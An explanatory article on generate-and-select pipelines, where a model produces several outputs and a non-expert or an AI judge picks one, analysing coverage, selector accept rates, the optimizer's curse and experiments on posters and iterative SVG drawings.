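# When AI Generates Many Options and a Non-Expert Picks One

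## What a generate-and-select pipeline is

In a generate-and-select pipeline, an AI model produces several outputs for one request and a person picks one. Image generators have long worked this way, and some chatbots and coding tools do too. The person choosing often could not have made the output herself and cannot fully judge it. Her choice may improve the result, but she may also pick an output with an error that looks right.

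Suppose a café owner wants a concert poster. She types the date, the band's name and the words "warm colours, 1960s look". The model returns eight posters in two rows of four. She looks them over for half a minute, picks one and sends it to the printer. Chen and Jiao (2026), in *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations*, used the same layout to imitate tools such as Midjourney and DALL-E, but made the posters by hand to control how much they differed.

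Each of the eight posters is a candidate, one of the outputs generated for the same request. The café owner is the selector, though a program can also do this job. Generating N candidates for a task and keeping one is usually called best-of-N, and here N is eight. Coverage is the probability that at least one candidate is right, which depends on having a standard for "right". For a poster, part of that standard is clear (the date is correct and people can read the lettering) and part is taste, where the owner's preference may be the only standard.

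If the best-looking of the eight candidates gives the wrong date, Friday 14 March, it is a plausible error, meaning a wrong candidate with the surface features that selectors take as signs of quality. A weak selector accepts wrong candidates almost as often as right ones. An owner who looks at the colours and never reads the date is a weak selector for dates, even if she has a good eye for design.

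### Three sources of a poor result

If the printed poster is disappointing, the problem can be the candidates, the choice among them or the request, and each needs a different fix.

The eight candidates may all have been bad. A selector cannot supply an answer that none of its candidates contains, a limit that *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) builds into its analysis. Extra attempts also help less than a model's average success rate suggests. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, solves an average problem in a set of competition mathematics problems 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include at least one correct answer 96% of the time. Calculated from the model's success rate on each problem, the figure is 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.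 Choosing more carefully does not help with those 44, which need a better model or at least a different one.

The owner may also pass over a good poster that was in the grid. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) shows how large this loss can be. Hou had a very small language model answer 512 school mathematics questions 32 times each. Coverage, the share of questions with at least one right answer, was 77%. An answer taken without any selection was right 21% of the time, so perfect selection would have added 56 percentage points. A selector that checked only whether an answer had the required format also scored 21%, because the format did not indicate whether the answer was right. These percentages do not transfer to larger models or to human selectors, but the measurement is unusually clear because Hou could grade all 16,384 answers.

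Selection can also make an answer worse. *Verification Beats Voting* starts from the majority vote among four answers and counts how often a selector replaces a wrong answer with a right one, and how often it does the reverse. If the two happen equally often, average accuracy stays the same, but different tasks come out wrong. When the candidates are all right or all wrong, the selector cannot affect correctness, so *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) measures selection only on tasks whose 32 candidates include both right and wrong answers.

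The remaining possibility is that the request left out something the model needed. For example, the owner may not have mentioned that the poster will hang across a busy road from the people who should read it. All eight posters could then meet the request as she wrote it and still have lettering too thin to read from that distance. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a public site where visitors put a question to two chatbots with web search and voted for the better answer. They had visitors judge the answers to their own questions because only the person asking knows the intent behind a question, while the model has only the wording.

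This looks like a bad batch to the café owner. Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026) note in *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* that non-experts rarely test their prompts systematically and tend to treat a single success or failure as evidence about the whole tool. So she may give up on the tool or ask for eight more posters, when adding one sentence to her request would have been enough. The grid might also remind her of what she forgot, which would help her write a better request. But she would not yet have selected anything, and selection fails only when she passes over a good candidate.

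### Why the choice matters more as candidates get cheaper

De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026), in *Innovating with Generative AI*, argue that many limits on innovation come from how people generate, judge and share ideas. A model that writes hundreds of product ideas ends a shortage of ideas but doesn't make people better at judging them. Judging may even get harder, because people rely on shortcuts when they have more to read. A model's output is fluent whether or not the idea is good, so a judge who mistakes polish for quality has many more chances to be wrong.

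This framework draws on earlier studies, several by the same researchers, and takes a qualified view of human bottlenecks. De Freitas and colleagues say AI systems can relieve some problems, including volume, for instance by sorting submissions so that people closely read only the ones that need it. They expect more lasting problems where judgement depends on lived experience, or where an organisation has reasons to want its past decisions confirmed.

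In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) make the related argument that computing power drives down the cost of producing an output, while the cost of checking one stays tied to human time. They use this to explain why the first products to catch on were chat, images and short pieces of code, which a user can check in seconds. On that account, the café owner has one of the easy jobs. A contract is harder, because a proper check may take hours while another draft costs next to nothing. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on discovery with AI, treats the extreme case, in which checking a candidate costs far more than generating it. The rate of discovery then depends mainly on how many candidates people can check, so someone who will read only eight drafts gains little from having eighty.

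Many systems have another model make the choice. That saves time, but different model judges make some of the same mistakes. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems got past at least six of eight model judges. Research on helping people judge is also comparatively scarce. In a survey that Youngblood and colleagues cite, 45% of publications on creativity-support tools dealt with generating ideas and 18% with evaluating them.

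### What makes a selector weak

The obvious reason a non-expert might choose badly is missing knowledge. "Non-expert" describes a person's relation to a task, so the same person can be good at selecting for one task and bad at it for another. A programmer with twenty years' experience may spot a bug at a glance and have no idea whether a liability clause would hold up in court. In the experiments of *Objection Overruled!* (2024), lay people who did not know who had written a piece of legal advice were more willing to act on a language model's advice than on lawyers' advice. Their willingness to act doesn't show whether the advice was sound, and they may have had good reasons for it. One possible explanation, which the paper raises but does not test, is that they mistook complicated language for quality. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024) found a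 similar gap between lay and expert judgement. On answers about dietetics and mental health, lay users agreed with a model acting as judge 80% of the time, more often than specialists did.

A selector who knows enough to catch an error may still miss it by skimming. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes users who skim a reply and paste all of it, and others who read it through and copy only what the task needs. Offering more candidates makes this problem worse when each takes long to read, since a selector can take in eight posters at a glance but needs a day to read eight legal memos.

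Some qualities show only after use. The café owner learns that the colours print badly only when the posters arrive. De Freitas and colleagues point out that people who screen product ideas have to judge them before anyone has built or sold the product. Expertise reduces this uncertainty but doesn't remove it, so even a specialist with plenty of time can be a weak selector in these cases.

Selectors who can't judge quality directly rely on what they can see, especially fluency and length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites several human preference datasets in which annotators tended to choose the longer answer, and others in which they favoured answers that agreed with the user's beliefs. A longer answer may be better, so citations are a clearer test, because one can check whether the source supports the claim. Miroyan and colleagues estimated how strongly various features of an answer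 were associated with winning a vote among visitors to their site, where a positive coefficient means that the feature helps. Voters rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285.

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of vote for questions about scientific literature and recruited 102 researchers for the first round. Supporting citations made an answer more likely to win (0.155), while irrelevant or contradicting ones made it less likely (−0.154). Length also mattered less, with a coefficient of 0.141 compared with 0.334 among Search Arena's visitors. Some of the difference may come from the set-up, since SciArena strips out formatting and gives both models the same retrieved papers. Still, one would expect people who know the literature to penalise bad citations, which Search Arena's visitors rewarded.

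Expertise does not reliably prevent a preference for longer answers, though. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the SciArena researchers' votes, adjusting for differences between models, subjects and question types, and found no reliable effect of length. But in a second dataset, with annotators at PhD level, one standard deviation of extra length raised an answer's chance of winning by 21.4 percentage points. That dataset has only 169 comparisons, all between the same two models, so the effect may partly reflect a preference for one of the models.

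### Picking one of several and approving a single output

Much of the research on how people use AI advice concerns approval, where a person sees one output and accepts or rejects it. The café owner with eight posters is picking, which means judging which option is best rather than whether one is good enough. Unless the person can also reject every option, one gets chosen even when all of them are bad. Zhao and colleagues gave their voters a "both bad" option, which received 587 of 20,832 votes.

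Psychologists have studied this contrast closely in eyewitness identification. The police can show a witness a single suspect, called a showup, or place the suspect in a lineup among people who look similar. *Theoretical vs. empirical discriminability* lists a series of experiments in which witnesses told guilty from innocent suspects better when they saw a whole lineup at once than when they saw a showup. John Wixted and Laura Mickes proposed in 2014 that witnesses who see faces side by side notice which features the faces share and stop relying on those. *Comparing the strength of the confidence-accuracy versus response time-accuracy relationship* gives the example of a culprit who was a young man with a dark beard. A witness may well identify an innocent bearded man who appears alone. If he appears among other bearded men, the beard is no longer informative, so the witness turns to the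 eyes.

The evidence is mixed. The study with the bearded man did not find the usual advantage of lineups over showups. *Do sequential lineups impair underlying discriminability?* compared faces shown together with faces shown one after another and found no easily detected difference in how well witnesses could tell the faces apart. It also notes that the chance of finding the right item falls as the set grows, which may cancel some of the benefit of comparing. But confidence does seem to be a weaker sign of accuracy when there is nothing to compare with. *Predicting accuracy in eyewitness showups* reports that confident identifications have generally been less accurate in showups than in lineups.

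The parallel with AI outputs is limited. If all eight posters are equally glossy, gloss, like the beard, no longer helps the owner choose, and she may look at the lettering instead. But if the glossiest poster has the wrong date, comparison draws her towards it. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found this effect in model judges, which favoured assertive, wordy or flattering answers more when choosing between two than when scoring each alone. A witness also remembers the right face, while someone choosing among eight legal clauses has no such memory, and comparison cannot bring out knowledge she lacks. Human raters often agree more on pairwise choices than on scores, according to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), but people who rely on the same wrong cue will also agree.

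The set of options also influences which one people pick. When Chen and Jiao asked 50 people which poster they liked most, 56% of the picks from varied sets were one of the two posters in the stylistic middle, compared with 25% expected by chance. A study that asked people whether they approved of each poster separately could not have detected this effect.

Findings about what persuades people to approve a single output should also apply when they pick from several, because they judge each candidate with the same knowledge and habits. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants who worked on questions with ChatGPT said that explanations, sources and inconsistencies influenced their trust. All three are present in a set of candidates, and inconsistencies are easier to see there because contradictory answers appear side by side.

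Acceptance rates carry over less well. Someone who approves 60% of wrong answers might also approve 60% of right ones, in which case her approval carries no information about which candidate to keep. If she approves 95% of right ones, it carries a good deal. A study of overreliance therefore can't show how well people would pick unless it reports how often they accept right advice as well as wrong advice. With both rates, approval data apply most directly to a person who does best-of-N one candidate at a time, rejecting a poster and asking for another until one passes.

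## How a selector's error rates limit the result

Suppose the café owner sees only two posters, and each is right with probability p, independently of the other. If both are right or both are wrong, her choice makes no difference. It matters when exactly one is right, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). Let q be the probability that she then picks the right one. Her overall chance of a right poster is

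p² + 2p(1 − p)q.

If she took either poster at random, her chance would be p. Subtracting p gives the gain from selection:

p(1 − p)(2q − 1).

With p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, she succeeds 55% of the time, while coverage is 75%. The second poster could have raised her success rate by 25 percentage points, but raised it by only 5.

That fraction, here 20%, is the captured gain. It is the increase in success from selection, divided by the difference between coverage and success without selection. For two candidates it equals 2q − 1 for any p. It is zero for a selector who tosses a coin and negative for one who usually prefers the wrong poster. The factor p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, so choosing between two candidates matters most when the model is right about half the time. At p = 0.95, even a perfect selector adds less than 5 points.

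The probability q only describes pairs. Larger sets are easier to describe with two rates. The true acceptance rate τ is the share of right candidates that the selector would accept, and the false acceptance rate f is the share of wrong candidates that she would accept. Suppose the owner accepts or rejects each of the two posters separately, and picks at random if she accepts both or neither. Then q = (1 + τ − f)/2, and the captured gain is τ − f. Someone who accepts 80% of right posters and 60% of wrong ones has q = 0.6, as in the example.

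Statisticians call τ − f Youden's index. In *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025) found that the lower an imperfect checker's index, the further the result of repeated sampling falls short of the best achievable.

### The precision ceiling

Iyengar gives an exact formula for N candidates. Let a = τp, the probability that a candidate is right and the selector accepts it. Let s = τp + f(1 − p), the probability that she accepts it at all. The probability of ending up with a right candidate is

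(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

Picking at random among the accepted candidates is equivalent to shuffling all the candidates and taking the first one the selector accepts. For the third candidate to be a successful pick, for example, she must reject the first two, with probability (1 − s)², and the third must be both right and accepted, with probability a. Adding these probabilities for positions 1 to N gives the formula. The formula therefore also applies to someone who sees one poster at a time and asks for another until she likes one, up to a limit of N.

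The formula assumes that candidates for a given task are independent of one another and that the selector judges each without regard to the others. She picks at random among those she accepts, and accepting none counts as a failure.

As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and success approaches a/s. This is the precision ceiling, the share of accepted candidates that are right. It is easiest to understand in odds, the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong:

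odds at the ceiling = p/(1 − p) × τ/f.

Selection multiplies the odds that the model's answer is right by τ/f, the rate at which the selector accepts right answers divided by the rate at which she accepts wrong ones. A ratio above 1 raises the odds of a right answer, and a ratio below 1 lowers them. Generating more candidates brings the result closer to its ceiling but cannot raise that ceiling.

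Take a model that is right 30% of the time, so that its odds are 3 to 7, and three selectors:

| Selector | Acceptance ratio | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 10 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.95, f = 0.05 | 19 | 29% | 70% | 87% | 89% |
| τ = 0.8, f = 0.4 | 2 | 24% | 44% | 46% | 46% |
| τ = 0.6, f = 0.9 | 0.67 | 18% | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| Coverage | – | 30% | 76% | 97% | 100% |

With ten candidates, the selector with τ = 0.8 and f = 0.4 fails more often than she succeeds, even though at least one candidate is almost certainly right and she accepts right candidates twice as often as wrong ones. The selector with τ = 0.6 and f = 0.9 does worse than someone who takes the first candidate without reading it. She might find wrong answers more impressive than correct ones.

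All three do worse than 30% with a single candidate, because a selector who rejects a right answer has no other candidate to choose. Iyengar shows this happening with software agents, whose share of programming issues resolved fell from 32.5% to 25.1% when a model-based checker could reject their only attempt.

A selector can be stricter without being better at telling right from wrong. A selector with τ = 0.2 and f = 0.1 has the same ratio of τ to f, and so the same ceiling, as one with τ = 0.8 and f = 0.4. The first selector needs more candidates to reach it, since she accepts 13% of them instead of 52%. Strictness helps only if it cuts f by a larger factor than τ.

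A checker that accepts most right answers can still have a low acceptance ratio. In Iyengar's data, eight language models judged answers to competition mathematics problems. A judge picked at random accepted 93% of the right answers and 51% of the wrong ones, a ratio of 1.8. Taking the majority of nine such verdicts slightly lowered the ratio, although voting can help when judges make different mistakes.

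An early experiment in *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) shows the resulting gap between coverage and success. The researchers sampled a small model up to 10,000 times on each of 128 mathematics problems. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. With the selection methods they tried, majority voting and scoring by a trained model, success rose at most from 40.50% to 41.41%. The model is long out of date, but the same arithmetic applies whenever someone has to choose among a model's outputs.

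The formula's p, τ and f describe a single task, so using averages over many tasks can mislead. Suppose the 30% model is right 55% of the time on half its tasks and 5% on the other half. For the selector with τ = 0.8 and f = 0.4, the average ceiling is then 40% instead of 46%. Variation in f raises the average ceiling instead. If she accepts 5% of wrong answers on topics she knows and 75% on topics she doesn't, her average f is still 0.4, but her average ceiling is 59%. Her ceiling is 87% on the familiar topics and 31% on the others, and she may not know which group a topic belongs to.

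### When quality is a matter of degree

A poster is rarely just right or wrong. Suppose instead that each candidate has a true quality, and that the selector perceives this quality plus an error. Both follow normal distributions, the error is independent of the quality, and ρ is the correlation between perceived and true quality. The selector picks the candidate that looks best. On average, her pick then beats the average candidate by

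ρ × (expected maximum of N standard normal values),

measured in standard deviations of true quality. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces a table of these maxima: 0.56 for two candidates, 0.85 for three, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten.

At ρ = 0.5, choosing from four posters gains about half a standard deviation, and choosing from ten gains 0.77. Choosing from four at ρ = 0.75 also gains 0.77, so a selector who learns to judge better can get as much from four candidates as she used to get from ten. With a positive ρ, the expected gain in this model has no upper limit as candidates are added, but it grows slowly. On average, the pick is better than a random draw when ρ is positive and worse when ρ is negative.

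The pick will look much better than it is, because only a share ρ² of the variation in perceived quality comes from true quality, so only ρ² of the pick's apparent advantage is real. At ρ = 0.5, the best-looking of ten posters seems to be about 3.1 standard deviations above average but is really 0.77 above, a quarter as much.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006), a paper about business decisions, named this effect. An analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Even if no estimate is biased, the recommended option will on average turn out worse than its estimate. The proof compares the pick with the option that is truly best. The pick's estimate is at least as high as the best option's, and its true value is no higher. The pick's overestimate is therefore at least as large as the best option's, which averages zero because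 its estimate is unbiased.

The effect is largest when the options are equally good, because the ranking then reflects only error. It shrinks as their true values move apart, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) recalculates the case of three options whose true values are one standard deviation of the error apart. It raises the average disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 of that standard deviation. The analyst still picks the best option 73% of the time.

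*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistics blog post that shares the paper's title, points out that the selector's estimate is too optimistic but her decision need not be bad. If the owner can judge all eight posters equally well, she should still print the one she likes best, but expect it to be less good than she estimated.

A selector can choose the wrong candidate when some are harder to judge than others. An error that affects every candidate equally doesn't change the ranking, but a candidate with a large error of its own is more likely to come first. Smith and Winkler recommend moving each estimate towards a prior expectation, and moving noisier estimates further. Suppose an owner is comparing two marketing plans. She can check the first plan's claims fairly well, with an error half as large as the real spread in quality, so she should keep 80% of its apparent advantage over the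 average. The second plan makes claims about distant markets, and her error is twice that spread, so she should keep 20%. If the first plan looks 1 point better than average and the second 2.5 points better, the adjusted figures are 0.8 and 0.5, and the first plan ranks higher.

Another remedy is to get a second opinion on the pick. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) proves that if one set of estimates is used to choose an option, a second, independent set gives an unbiased estimate of its value. The second judge's errors must be independent of the first's, because a friend who is impressed by the same glossy colours will repeat the owner's overestimate.

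### Errors that look better than the truth

The result that more candidates always help depends on extreme errors being very rare, as they are under a normal distribution. A distribution has heavy tails if extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. If errors have much heavier tails than true quality, a candidate that looks exceptionally good probably does so because of a large error. As N grows, the average quality of the pick can then rise for a while before falling back towards that of a random draw. If true quality has heavy tails and errors are modest, a candidate that looks much better than the rest probably is much better.

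A small flaw in a selector's judgement can make most selections fail when there are many candidates. Suppose the model is right 30% of the time and the selector recognises right answers perfectly, except that 2% of candidates contain an error so persuasive that she prefers them to everything else. She succeeds when the set contains at least one right answer and no persuasive error, which has probability 0.98^N − 0.68^N for N candidates. Her success rate rises from 30% with one candidate to about 80% with eight, then falls to 55% with 30 and 13% with 100, because larger sets are more likely to include a persuasive error.

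Iyengar proves the general version of this. When a selector takes the highest-scoring candidate, success for large N depends on how often candidates at the very top of the score range are right. The selector's average accuracy over ordinary candidates no longer matters. The paper's measurements show that selecting this way can help or hurt. One scoring system's top answer was right 86–93% of the time on competition mathematics, against about 81% for selection by judges who only accept or reject. That success would not have predicted the system's result on a set of graduate-level science questions, where its top answer was right about 43% of the time, less than the 46–49% from a single accept-or-reject verdict on each candidate.

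People probably have such blind spots for plausible errors too, and an error that occurs two times in a hundred is hard to detect in a small trial. A selector who tries a tool a few times, with four candidates each time, may never see one.

### Why extra attempts can do harm

So far a wrong answer and no answer have counted as equally bad, but a wrong answer is often worse. If the café owner likes none of the posters, she can reuse last year's, but if she prints 200 with the wrong date, she has paid for them and may lose customers. Let a right answer be worth 1, no answer 0, and a wrong answer −c.

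If all tasks are equally hard, each accepted answer is right with probability a/s, however many rejections came before it, so accepting answers is worthwhile only if a/s is above c/(1 + c). When a/s is above this threshold and candidates cost nothing, more attempts are always better. Otherwise, if a/s is not above the threshold, the best number of attempts is zero. At c = 4, accepted answers must be right more than 80% of the time. In the table above, the selector with τ = 0.95 and f = 0.05 meets this standard, but the one with τ = 0.8 and f = 0.4 would do better not to use the model.

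Because real tasks vary in difficulty, there is a best number of attempts, beyond which more attempts make the expected result worse. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this effect using programs written by models of the time. They drew 200 programs for each task in a coding benchmark, accepted the first one that passed the benchmark's own tests, and used a much larger set of tests to check whether it was correct. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted. At high enough penalties, it was zero. They ignored the price of computing, so the only penalty was for wrong programs that passed the benchmark's tests.

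Easy tasks usually yield an acceptable answer at once, so the tasks that remain after several rejections are mostly hard ones, on which a wrong answer is more likely to be the first to pass. Stroebl and colleagues built a small model of this, with values taken from one of their language models. In the model, 58% of tasks are easy, with an 87% chance of a right program per attempt, and the rest are hard, with a 13% chance. The tests pass every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These values imply that 16% of the programs accepted on the first attempt are wrong, rising to 42% on the second and 58% on the third. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the third attempt does more harm than good on average.

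The share of wrong programs rose only gradually for some model families, and Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive explanation for the difference between families. The best number of attempts was also much higher when errors did little harm. So a limit of five attempts is not a general rule, and anyone setting a limit needs to know how the error rate changes with each attempt on their own tasks.

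*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with human experts as the final judges. It grouped mathematics problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic checker accepted a solution. Experts then examined a sample of the accepted solutions. They judged 28% to be false when the model had needed two attempts, 35% when it had needed three or four, and 49% when it had needed five to eight.

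Two language models that graded the same solutions also found more errors in the later groups, but far fewer overall. For problems that took five to eight attempts, one model put the share of false solutions at 24% and the other at 13%. An operator who relied on either model would have seen the trend but badly underestimated how many solutions were false.

If the owner rejects eleven versions of a contract clause and accepts the twelfth, the twelfth deserves a closer look than a first version would have, because eleven rejections suggest that the task is difficult for the model. But she may feel that her persistence has paid off, and she may be tired of reading by then and check the twelfth version less closely.

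Switching to a better model also changes the selector's error rates. Iyengar found that the same benchmark tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model from 2023, and 31% of those by the much stronger GPT-4o, so the stronger model's mistakes were harder to catch. Yet Stroebl and colleagues found that programs accepted from stronger models were more often right. Both can be true because the odds at the ceiling depend on p as well as f, and a stronger model makes fewer mistakes. Similarly, an acceptance ratio measured for a human selector on last year's model may greatly overstate how well that person can judge the output of this year's.

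### Where people depart from the formula

Unlike a program, a person may tire and check later candidates less carefully, which can reverse the benefit of a larger set. Suppose the selector with τ = 0.95 and f = 0.05 reads four candidates carefully and succeeds 70% of the time. Now suppose she gets ten candidates, reads four with the same care, and skims the other six, accepting 80% of those whether or not they are right. If she then picks at random from everything she accepted, her success rate falls to 42%, because the skimmed candidates she accepts usually outnumber the ones she checked properly. She would have done better to stop at four or to pick only from those she had read carefully. These numbers are invented, but any selector whose attention runs out faces some version of this problem.

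Comparison also violates the assumption that each judgement is independent. When the owner sees her posters side by side, her τ and f for each one depend on the other posters in the set. Anyone auditing a pipeline therefore has to estimate these rates in the format that selectors use.

The candidates are also not always independent. Eight drafts from one model may repeat the same mistake, so they offer much less than eight separate chances of a right answer. Iyengar notes that the formula doesn't account for duplicates and near-duplicates and may therefore be wrong, especially when N is large. Repeated mistakes can also mislead the owner. If all eight posters give the same wrong date, it looks correct because she has no other date to compare it with.

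Many interfaces require a pick even when the person likes none of the options. Mukherjee and colleagues analyse a similar rule for programs, which returns one of the candidates even if the checker accepts none. Picking at random when all are rejected adds (1 − τ)p(1 − s)^(N−1) to the success rate, so it can never lower that rate. With a single candidate, it restores the full 30% in the example above. But a candidate picked after the selector has rejected the whole set is seldom right. The chance is 12.5% for the selector with τ = 0.8 and f = 0.4, and about 2% for the one with τ = 0.95 and f = 0.05. Where a wrong answer is worse than no answer, an interface without a "none of these" button prevents a careful selector from giving its most useful response, which is to reject every option.

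## Choosing among pictures

Pictures are relatively easy for an untrained person to choose among because most of what matters is visible. Someone who cannot draw a giraffe can still tell which of two drawings looks more like one. *Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding* (Hu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) reports 20 experiments on untrained selectors with 737 people, 120 of whom only rated the results. In vibe coding, a person describes in everyday language what a program should do, and a model writes the code.

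### Fifteen rounds of redrawing

Each chain of drawings began with a reference picture of an animal, such as a shark or a panda. An instructor described the picture to GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. The model then drew it in SVG, a format that stores pictures as code. In later rounds, the instructor saw the current drawing beside the reference and asked for changes. From the third round on, a selector first compared the newest drawing with the previous one and kept whichever looked more like the reference.

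In the main experiment, 49 people worked on 30 chains. Each person selected a drawing, gave one instruction and then moved to another chain. In a second set of chains, GPT-5 did the selecting and instructing. Raters scored each drawing's similarity to the reference from 1 to 7. The first drawings in both sets scored about the same. The human-led chains then improved while the AI-led chains got worse, and by the end the human-led chains scored 1.01 points higher. Ten people who worked through whole chains alone did about as well as the groups, so the improvement did not depend on many people taking turns.

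People both selected and instructed, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection. Hu and colleagues therefore ran chains in which every new drawing went forward, whether it was better or worse. Without selection, human-led chains averaged 2.26 over the last three rounds, compared with 2.70 with selection, a drop of 0.44 points or 0.62 standard deviations. AI-led chains averaged about 1.7 with or without selection.

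The raters scored each round's new drawing whether or not the next selector kept it, so the 0.44-point gain came from giving instructors a better drawing to work on. A final choice between the last two drawings would probably have added a little more. The reported uncertainty is probably too small, because Hu and colleagues resampled individual drawings even though neighbouring drawings in a chain have much in common. Even the best arrangement they tried stayed below 3 on the seven-point scale.

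### Swapping the roles

Hu and colleagues also split the two jobs between people and GPT-5. These are the average ratings over the last three rounds:

| Instructor | Human selector | AI selector | No selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 2.70 | 2.88 | 2.26 |
| AI | 2.27 | 1.68 | 1.68 |

Replacing the AI instructor with a person in the all-AI chains raised the rating by 1.20 points, while replacing the AI selector raised it by 0.59, so people were most useful as instructors. When a person gave the instructions, GPT-5 selected at least as well as a person did, though its 0.18-point lead could be chance. Hu and colleagues conclude that people should set the direction and can often leave evaluation to AI.

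That advice depends on who gives the instructions. GPT-5's choices added 0.62 points when a person gave the instructions and nothing when GPT-5 did. Human choices helped in both cases, somewhat more when GPT-5 gave the instructions. A person who only chose between drawings made from GPT-5's instructions did about as well as a person who only gave instructions (2.27 and 2.26), although the first figure comes from just ten chains.

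Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-5's instructions already follow a fixed preference, so choosing drawings by the same preference corrects nothing. As a rater, GPT-5 scored AI-led and human-led drawings about equally overall, while people's ratings of the two differed by 0.68 points. In the early rounds, GPT-5 scored the AI-led drawings higher. The suggested explanation doesn't show why the same model chose so well among drawings made to human instructions. Perhaps those drawings differed in ways it could detect, but the experiments did not test that.

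People wrote instructions averaging 18 words, mostly about what to change, while GPT-5's averaged 755 words and described the animal in detail. Limiting GPT-5 to 10, 20 or 30 words did not stop the decline.

Selectors also differed in how often they accepted new drawings. People accepted 66% of drawings made from human instructions and 34% of those made from GPT-5's. GPT-5 accepted 38% of those made from human instructions. These rates combine improvements with steps backwards, so they are not the τ and f of the previous section. Raters scored nearly every drawing, so one could estimate τ and f from the published data, but only roughly, because each drawing received about three ratings.

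In the role-swap experiments, GPT-5 compared the drawings' code without seeing the drawings. When Hu and colleagues showed it only the drawings, the gap between AI-led and human-led chains was 0.59 points, but the AI-led chains still didn't improve over the rounds. When GPT-5 saw both the code and the drawings, the gap was 1.25 points. The AI-led chains also didn't improve when GPT-5 judged by a detailed rubric and wrote feedback.

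These results date from November 2025 to February 2026, and the AI-led scores are probably out of date. Even then, a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, reached 2.25 in both roles. In *Code-driven AI illustrations are more useful than images from dedicated image models*, published in November 2026, the programmer Willison (2026) judged that models from the second half of the year were much better at visual design than earlier ones. Willison had one of them, Gemini 4 Neon, make a conservation poster in SVG, but still had to point out text that overflowed its box, partly because the software didn't let the model see its drawing. Seeing the drawing may not be enough for small models. In *Evaluating Constrained Iterative Refinement for Scalable Vector Graphics Generation with Off-the-Shelf VLMs*, Perlman, Beetham and colleagues (2026) let two small models view and revise their drawings, with inconsistent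 effects on quality.

### Why selection helps in a chain

A simple model shows what a selector has to achieve. Suppose each new drawing is one step better than the previous one with probability b, and otherwise one step worse. The selector keeps the better of the two with probability q. Without selection, the chain moves 2b − 1 steps per round on average. With selection, it gains a step when the new drawing is better and she keeps it, and loses one when it is worse and she keeps it:

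bq − (1 − b)(1 − q) = b + q − 1.

The difference is q − b, so selection helps only if she is right more often than the newest drawing is better. At b = 0.5 and q = 0.6, she adds a tenth of a step per round, or 1.3 steps over the 13 selections in a chain. At the same b and q = 0.9, she adds 5.2 steps. If the instructor is so good that b = 0.8, a selector with q = 0.7 does harm, and accepting every new drawing would be better. Selection can help much more when the instructor's changes usually make the drawing worse, which fits the larger benefit of human selection when GPT-5 gave the instructions.

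A mediocre selector choosing from a single batch of candidates soon reaches her precision ceiling. In a chain of rounds, her small advantage can accumulate because each round starts from what she kept in the last. Progress in real chains must eventually slow, as the remaining faults become harder to describe and fix.

The task also made it easy to choose correctly. The reference picture was in view, so the selector didn't need to remember or imagine the goal. She had only two drawings to compare, and if the newest one was worse, she could return to the previous one and lose only one round. Few tasks have all these advantages. A program, for example, has to work as well as look right.

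However, once a selector had accepted a worse drawing, the better one was gone, and later instructors had to fix the worse one. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues randomly assigned turns to people or GPT-5. Chains in which people took three quarters of the turns did not improve over the rounds and ended at 2.23, well below the 2.70 of all-human chains.

### Eight posters in a grid

The café owner has no reference picture, and she sees all her candidates at once. Chen and Jiao studied this kind of choice with their hand-made posters. For each of eight themes, they ordered posters by style from sparse (−3) to busy (+3) and built two sets of eight. The varied set had two posters at 0 and one at every other position. The similar set had four at 0, two at −1 and two at +1.

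People chose a central poster as their favourite in 34% of trials with similar sets and 56% of trials with varied ones. Chance is 25% for both, because Chen and Jiao counted only two posters in each set as central. They conclude that more variety draws people towards the middle. They attribute this to ensemble perception, the ability to take in the average of a group of objects at a glance. On this account, the average of the grid influences how people judge each poster.

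But the way picks were counted could explain the whole difference. The similar sets contained two more posters at position 0, and Chen and Jiao did not count picks of those as central. Suppose the set has no effect on taste, people prefer middling posters, and each step away from the centre makes a poster 0.47 times as likely to be picked. In a varied set, the two central posters have a weight of 1 each, and the other pairs have weights of 0.47, 0.22 and 0.10 per poster as they get further out. The central pair then receives 2/3.59 of the picks, or 56%. In a similar set, the two counted posters compete with two more of weight 1 and four of weight 0.47, so they receive 2/5.88, or 34%. Both figures match the experiment.

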